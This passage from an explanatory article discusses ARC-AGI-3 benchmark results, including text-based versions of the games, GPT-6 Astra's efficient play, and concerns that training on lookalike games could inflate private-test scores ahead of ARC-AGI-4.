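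A score also depends on how a game presents information. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, cleared every level of all five. People also lost their advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that the original games were hard for models partly because of their pictures and spatial puzzles.

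The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% with the right harness. But a harness built by people who know similar games can include hints about what to look for, so this result doesn't show that the model could have made sense of the pictures without help. The text games aren't conclusive either, since their logic is only roughly the same and the public games are easier than the private ones.

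#### What a perfect score leaves open

By September 2026, the best model was learning these games faster than most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. An agent that only recognised a familiar game would have less need to do this.

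A private test can't show how much practice a model has had on similar games. The foundation worries that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games and train on them until little in the private games was new. It believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

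If a developer trained on lookalikes, the private games would test interpolation, like Lee and Chung's target speeds between 0.5 and 3. The same 100% would then be weaker evidence of how the model would handle a game from outside the family. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by knowing the training data or testing the model on a new family of tasks. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.
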